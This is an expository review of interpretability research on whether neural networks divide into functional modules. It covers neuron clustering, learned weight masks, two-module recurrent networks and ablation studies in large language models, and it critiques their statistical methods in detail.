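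## Do clusters of connected neurons do separate jobs?

Filan and colleagues showed that the wiring of some trained networks divides into clusters more cleanly than chance would explain. Hod and colleagues, including Filan, then tested what such clusters do. They trained five copies each of multilayer perceptrons and small convolutional networks on digits, and of VGG networks on CIFAR-10. They also used three larger networks that others had trained on ImageNet.

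The researchers found clusters in four ways, linking units by either their weights or the correlations between their activations, and clustering either the whole network at once or one layer with its neighbours. They then split each cluster by layer into subclusters, because layers differ in what they represent. For each subcluster, they drew 19 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer.

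### Importance and coherence

A specialised subcluster should do something the network needs, and should do only that. Hod and colleagues turned these two expectations into two proxies: importance, and *coherence*, which is how far the subcluster's units respond to related features of the input. They measured importance in one way and coherence in three:

| Measurement | Proxy | Definition | Sign of specialisation |
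|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Importance | Fall in test accuracy after ablating the subcluster | High |
| Class range | Coherence | Largest fall for any class minus the smallest | High |
| Visualisation score | Coherence | Total size of the subcluster's activations for an image synthesised to maximise it | High |
| Output entropy | Coherence | How evenly the network spreads its answer over the labels when shown that image | Low |

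If ablating a subcluster lowers accuracy by 12 points for cats and 1 point for ships, with the other classes in between, the class range is 11 points. A high visualisation score means that a single image can strongly excite all the units at once, which suggests that they detect related things. Low output entropy means that the network assigns most of the probability for this image to one class.

### The Fisher statistic

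With 19 random sets for comparison, a subcluster can take any of 20 ranks. Hod and colleagues convert rank r into a percentile,

p = (r − ½)/20,

which is 0.025 for a subcluster that beats all its random sets and 0.975 for one that loses to all of them. They combine the percentiles of a network's n subclusters into

F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ.

The logarithm gives most of the weight to the top ranks. A subcluster in first place adds 3.69 to the sum, one in tenth place adds 0.74, and one in last place adds 0.03.

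If percentiles could take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the average of −ln p would be exactly 1. With only 20 possible values, it is

−(1/20) × (ln 0.025 + ln 0.075 + … + ln 0.975) ≈ 0.98.

The null value is 0.98 rather than 1 because −ln p rises steeply as p approaches zero, so its value at the middle of an interval is lower than its average over the interval. Between 0 and 0.05, the average is 4.00, but the value at 0.025 is 3.69. This interval accounts for nearly nine tenths of the shortfall. With 99 random sets instead of 19, the null value would be 0.997.

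Hod and colleagues compute a p-value using Fisher's method for combining tests. If the percentiles are independent and uniform, 2nF follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, so F averages 1. Since the true null average is 0.98, the test is slightly conservative.

### Five runs and eighty tests

Each of the smaller network types has five trained copies and therefore five p-values. Hod and colleagues average them and ask how often five random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an average that low. For an average m of 0.2 or less, the answer is

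(5m)⁵/120.

Five p-values of 0.1 therefore combine into 0.00026. Averaging also prevents one exceptional copy from determining the result. If one copy has a p-value of 0.000001 and the other four have 0.5, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.00025. The average of the five is 0.4, which gives a combined p-value of 0.22.

The published results contain 80 such p-values for different networks, clusterings and measurements. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 40 of them are significant, with a threshold of 0.025. The paper says that the correction assumes that the experiments are independent, although many of the 80 results come from the same trained networks.

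A similar problem affects the subclusters within one network. Two subclusters in neighbouring layers may belong to the same cluster because strong weights connect them, so if that pathway matters, both will rank high. Within a layer, the dependence can go the other way, because subclusters cannot share units. If one contains the most important units, the others cannot contain them.

Positive dependence between subclusters makes p-values too small. For 100 independent subclusters, a Fisher statistic of 1.2 gives a p-value of about 0.03. If the subclusters came in 50 pairs, and the two in each pair always had the same rank, only 50 ranks would be independent, and the same statistic would give a p-value of about 0.08. Such dependence is unlikely to explain the smallest p-values Hod and colleagues report, some of which are below 10⁻⁵⁰, but it could matter for a result such as p = 0.021.

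They could have avoided the independence assumption without any extra ablations. Instead of drawing 19 separate random sets for each subcluster, they could have randomly divided every layer 19 times into groups the same sizes as its subclusters. Ranking the real division as a whole against the 19 random ones would preserve the dependence within a layer. The probability that the real division would rank first by chance in all five copies of a network would be 1/20⁵, or about one in 3 million.

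### When two summaries disagree

The Fisher statistic depends on ranks, so it does not measure how much more important the subclusters are than their random sets. Hod and colleagues measure this by averaging 2x/(x + μ) over the subclusters, where x is the result for a subcluster and μ is the average result for its random sets.

The two summaries can lead to opposite conclusions. For the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, clustered by the weights of the whole network, the Fisher statistic for accuracy drop was 1.50 (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), but the effect measure was 0.682, well below 1. Hod and colleagues explain that some of the subclusters are unusually important, while the typical one is no more important than a random set.

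Ten invented subclusters show how this can happen. Each has random sets with an average loss of 1 point:

| Subclusters | Loss from each (points) | Rank of 20 | −ln p | 2x/(x + μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 1st | 3.69 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 20th | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Average | 1.26 | | 1.49 | 0.71 |

Both summaries are close to those for the VGG networks. Six of the ten subclusters matter less than any of their random sets, but the four important ones raise the Fisher statistic because it gives so much weight to ranking first.

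An effect measure below 1 is also easy to misread as meaning that removing a subcluster does less damage on average than removing a random set. In the example, the average loss is 1.26 points for subclusters and 1 point for random sets, yet the effect measure is 0.71. The formula gives each subcluster at most 2, however much damage its removal does, so a few very large losses cannot offset many small ones.

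Even random sets would usually score below 1 on average. Suppose removing a random set causes a loss of either 0 or 2 points, with equal probability. The average loss μ is 1, so the sets score either 0 or 1.33, with an average of 0.67. A value of 0.682 is therefore weak evidence that the VGG subclusters matter less than random sets. Scoring each random set against the others in the same way would give a fairer benchmark.

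The number of clusters also affects the summary statistics. With 8 clusters instead of 16, the Fisher statistic for these networks was 1.85 and the effect measure was 0.910.

### What the clusters turned out to do

The following table counts results across five networks and four clustering methods. The last column counts effect measures more than two standard errors from 1 in the direction of specialisation.

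| Measurement | Significant Fisher statistic | Effect measure favours specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Class range | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Visualisation score | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Output entropy | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

In almost every case, the clusters contained unusually important sets of units, and clusters based only on weights did about as well as those based on activations. But the random sets used for comparison were matched only for size and layer, which leaves other explanations open. Clustering by weights may put strongly connected units in one subcluster and nearly unused ones in another. The strong subcluster would then rank first and the weak one last, and the Fisher statistic would be high even if neither did a distinct job. Matching the random sets for weight magnitude as well would test this.

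Redundancy is another possible explanation. If a cluster contains several copies of the same detector, ablating the cluster removes them all, while ablating a random set of neurons usually leaves some copies intact. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy doesn't fully explain the results, partly because networks trained without dropout, which should have less redundancy, also gave positive results. However, their tables list identical numbers for two different kinds of measurement on those networks, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

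The tests found little evidence that clusters specialise in particular classes, such as one cluster for cats and another for ships. In VGG-16, removing subclusters from the network-wide weight clusters did more damage than removing random sets (an effect measure of 1.205), but the damage was spread more evenly over the classes (0.790). The only two significant results for class range, which measures how much the damage varies between classes, came from the CIFAR-10 VGGs, and both effect measures were also below 1.

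The visualisation scores suggest that units in a subcluster respond to related features that several classes share. The evidence is strongest for clusters based on correlated activations, which had effect measures of 1.33 and 1.38 in the CIFAR-10 VGGs. This is also the least surprising result, because units that tend to be active together are bound to be easier to excite with one image. Clusters based on weights scored 0.87 and 1.01 in the same networks, and between 1.04 and 1.10 in the larger VGGs. For a single subcluster, an effect measure of 1.10 would mean a visualisation score 22% higher than the random average.

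Hod and colleagues also give an example in which the jobs are known, a network that adds two digits shown side by side in an image. Nearly all the clusters in its first layer responded mainly to one side of the image, unlike random sets of neurons. This result is almost guaranteed for clusters based on weights, because a first-layer neuron's weights from the pixels determine which side it responds to.

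Establishing that two clusters do separate jobs would require a double dissociation between the clusters and two sub-tasks, which importance and coherence do not show. Hod and colleagues present their measures as a way to screen for sets of units that deserve closer study.

### Learned weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with a sub-task and searching for the weights that perform it. They studied weights instead of units because two functions can use the same unit through different connections.

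Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight an adjustable number l, so that the weight is kept with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). This probability starts at 0.9.
3. Draw a random mask from these probabilities, set the dropped weights to zero, and run the network on one sub-task.
4. Adjust the numbers to reduce the error on the sub-task, plus a penalty that favours dropping weights. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
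5. Keep the weights whose probability ends above 0.5. They form the module for that sub-task.

The mask can only keep or drop a weight. If it could also rescale weights, it might create a new function instead of revealing one the network already had. Keeping only the weights the mask selects tests whether they are sufficient for the sub-task. Inverting the mask, which removes those weights and keeps the rest, tests whether they are necessary.

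Csordás and colleagues looked for two properties. A network *specialises* if it uses different weights for different functions. It *reuses* a module if it performs the same function with the same weights wherever that function is needed.

One test of specialisation used networks trained to add or multiply two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks, which mark the weights each operation uses, shared more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialisation. Multiplication used about 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the overlap could be at most about 26% (1/3.8), even if multiplication used every weight that addition did.

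To test reuse, they trained networks to perform two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. Both sums keep only the last two digits, so guessing would be right 1% of the time. They used a feedforward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network with a controlled memory:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | None | 100% | 100% |
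| Feedforward | Module for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Module for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | None | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | Module for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Module for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This is a clear double dissociation, but both modules do addition because the networks learned the same function twice. A double dissociation can therefore show that two sets of weights are separate without showing that they compute different things.

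Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network would have to carry both pairs of numbers to one adder in the same format and then send each answer to the right output. Ordinary weights change the format of the information as they carry it.

They found the same lack of reuse when a network learned a series of digit tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. The network could have learned a new first layer to undo each shuffle and reused the later layers. Instead, tasks shared less than 20% of their weights while unused weights remained available.

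In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. The networks first learned from all kinds of command. The researchers then trained a mask on a set in which "jump" appeared only by itself, although other actions appeared in combinations. The masked network did much worse on combinations with "jump". In an LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for that move. A general rule for "twice" would have used the same weights for every action, so the network had evidently relied on weights for particular combinations.

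Hod and colleagues found little sign that clusters in image networks served particular classes, but Csordás and colleagues found class-specific weights in such networks, again using masks. When they trained a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy fell sharply on the missing class and only slightly on the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often have blue backgrounds. The two studies are compatible because weights that serve one class need not belong to units that form a cluster.

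Training a mask might create the module it appears to find, since earlier research had shown that a suitable mask can make even a network with random weights perform a task. Csordás and colleagues therefore applied finished masks to only the early or only the late layers. In most cases the masked layers still worked with the unmasked ones, which suggests that the mask had preserved the original computation. A large feedforward network was an exception. In a separate check, two masks trained for the same pair of image classes both kept, on average, 93% of the weights that either kept.

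Béna and Goodman tested masks on trained and untrained (random) networks made of two connected halves. The masks performed substantially better on the trained networks, so mask training alone does not explain the masks' performance.

### Does separate wiring produce separate jobs?

Those two-part networks are also the most direct test of whether structural modules become functional modules, because the experimenters set the wiring. In the 2021 version, the mask-based measure of specialisation rose substantially once Q reached about 0.4, but the other two measures stayed low until the halves were almost disconnected.

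Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, extended this work with modules of 25 neurons each. They again found only weak specialisation at Q values just above 0.4. The task requires each module to send the other only one bit, but at Q = 0.4 it still has about 69 of the 625 possible connections to the other module, which can carry much more information about the digit.

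They kept versions of two earlier measures but replaced the mask-based one with ablation of a module. The 2021 paper shows why the measure that reads digits from a module's activity needs a narrow output stage. Retraining the whole output stage gave excellent results even when the module's recurrent weights were random, so the measure could not be used to tell what the module had learned. Forcing the information through five neurons solved this problem.

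The 2025 study also varied the inputs, the size of the modules and the way they connect to the rest of the network:

- Specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one then says a lot about the other.
- When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on how few connections joined the modules.
- When both modules received both digits, specialisation depended mainly on their size, and appeared when one module was too small to recognise both.
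- When the modules fed into a shared output stage, they specialised more than when they competed to give the answer. With competition, one module often took over the decisions and had to know both digits.

In the last case, the network may still have a division of labour, with one module computing the decision and the other supplying information. The measures score this as a lack of specialisation because they detect only a division by digit.

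Specialisation also changed while a network processed a single input. When many connections joined the modules, specialisation fell as soon as the modules began to communicate. If one digit appeared before the other, the module that had not yet received its own digit temporarily specialised in the other one. Measuring specialisation only at the last step would miss these changes.

Separate wiring can correspond to separate jobs when training encourages modularity more strongly. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) trained networks to move through simple simulated environments, using a setting that encourages modularity. As the setting became stronger, the networks split into isolated modules, one for movement along each axis, but beyond a certain strength performance collapsed. The split into isolated modules agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that functional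 separation requires modules to be almost disconnected, at least in small networks.

### Separate neurons in large language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looks for functional modules in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It uses 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

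For each task, they estimated every neuron's contribution in much the same way as Hanna and colleagues did for connections, then kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest positive contributions. On average, the sets for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% if the tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% if they were in different domains. If each set had 2,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 457 neurons within a domain and about 117 across domains. Random sets of that size would share about two, so even tasks from different domains share many important neurons.

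They then ablated the neurons for one task and tested the model on another, which avoids choosing and measuring on the same task. The table gives the average losses in percentage points:

| Domain | Own neurons removed, loss on its other tasks | Own neurons removed, loss in other domains | Other domains' neurons removed, loss in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
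| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The pattern crosses over in both directions, as a double dissociation requires, and includes the contrast between language and arithmetic that AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test. The differences were significant for every domain except social reasoning (p = 0.074 and 0.146). All six models showed the overall effect. With each model counted as one observation, the average difference between losses within and across domains is 20.9 points (standard deviation 3.2, p ≈ 0.00002).

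The main analysis has no random sets of neurons, but the sets from other domains serve a similar purpose. They are the same size, and their neurons also matter to some task. They mostly come from the same middle and late layers, although many of the language neurons are in early layers.

The main ablation method could exaggerate the separation. It replaces a neuron's activation with its value for the other prompt in the pair, so a neuron that responds identically to "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" stays unchanged even if arithmetic depends on it. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in one model with zero and mean ablation, which can disturb such neurons, and again found larger losses within domains than across them.

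The separation also depends on counting only the most influential neurons. In the same model, removing the top 0.1% of neurons for a domain lowered performance by 18.3 points in that domain and 2.0 points in others. Removing the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The domains therefore have distinct top-ranked neurons but share more of the lower-ranked ones.

Han and colleagues tested whether tasks group together merely because of their wording by analysing GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from the other tasks but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. They also found that similarity of meaning between prompts did not fully explain the overlap. But GPT-2 differs from the other six models in much more than reasoning ability, so a partly trained copy of one of them would be a closer comparison.

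Their significance test shuffles the domain labels among the 46 tasks as if the tasks were independent, but many are closely related. Eight of the arithmetic tasks vary in whether they use two or three numbers, whether the numbers are written as digits or words, and which of two types of operation they use. Three of the eight language tasks concern agreement between words such as "these" and a noun. Some of the overlap within domains must therefore come from near-identical tasks. Keeping related tasks together during the shuffle would give a stricter test.

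*Steering at the Source* (2026) gives less complete evidence for a persona module. It selected attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B that contribute strongly to a persona set by the prompt, and ablated them one after another. Expression of the persona fell sharply, while removing random heads had no such effect. General knowledge and the coherence of the text stayed stable, and instruction following did not decline as heads in the first two of the three layers were ablated. These controls are useful but establish only a single dissociation, and a persona might simply be easier to disrupt than knowledge.

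Finished models also cannot show how reliably training produces such divisions. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) is better suited to that question. It trains a small transformer on five rules at once in each of 23 independent runs, so each run can count as one observation.

Han and colleagues chose their neurons by function and did not test whether neurons for the same domain are strongly connected to one another. A researcher could measure the connections within and between the four sets and compare them with those of random sets from the same layers. Without this comparison, the results support functional modules in these models but are not evidence for or against structural ones.
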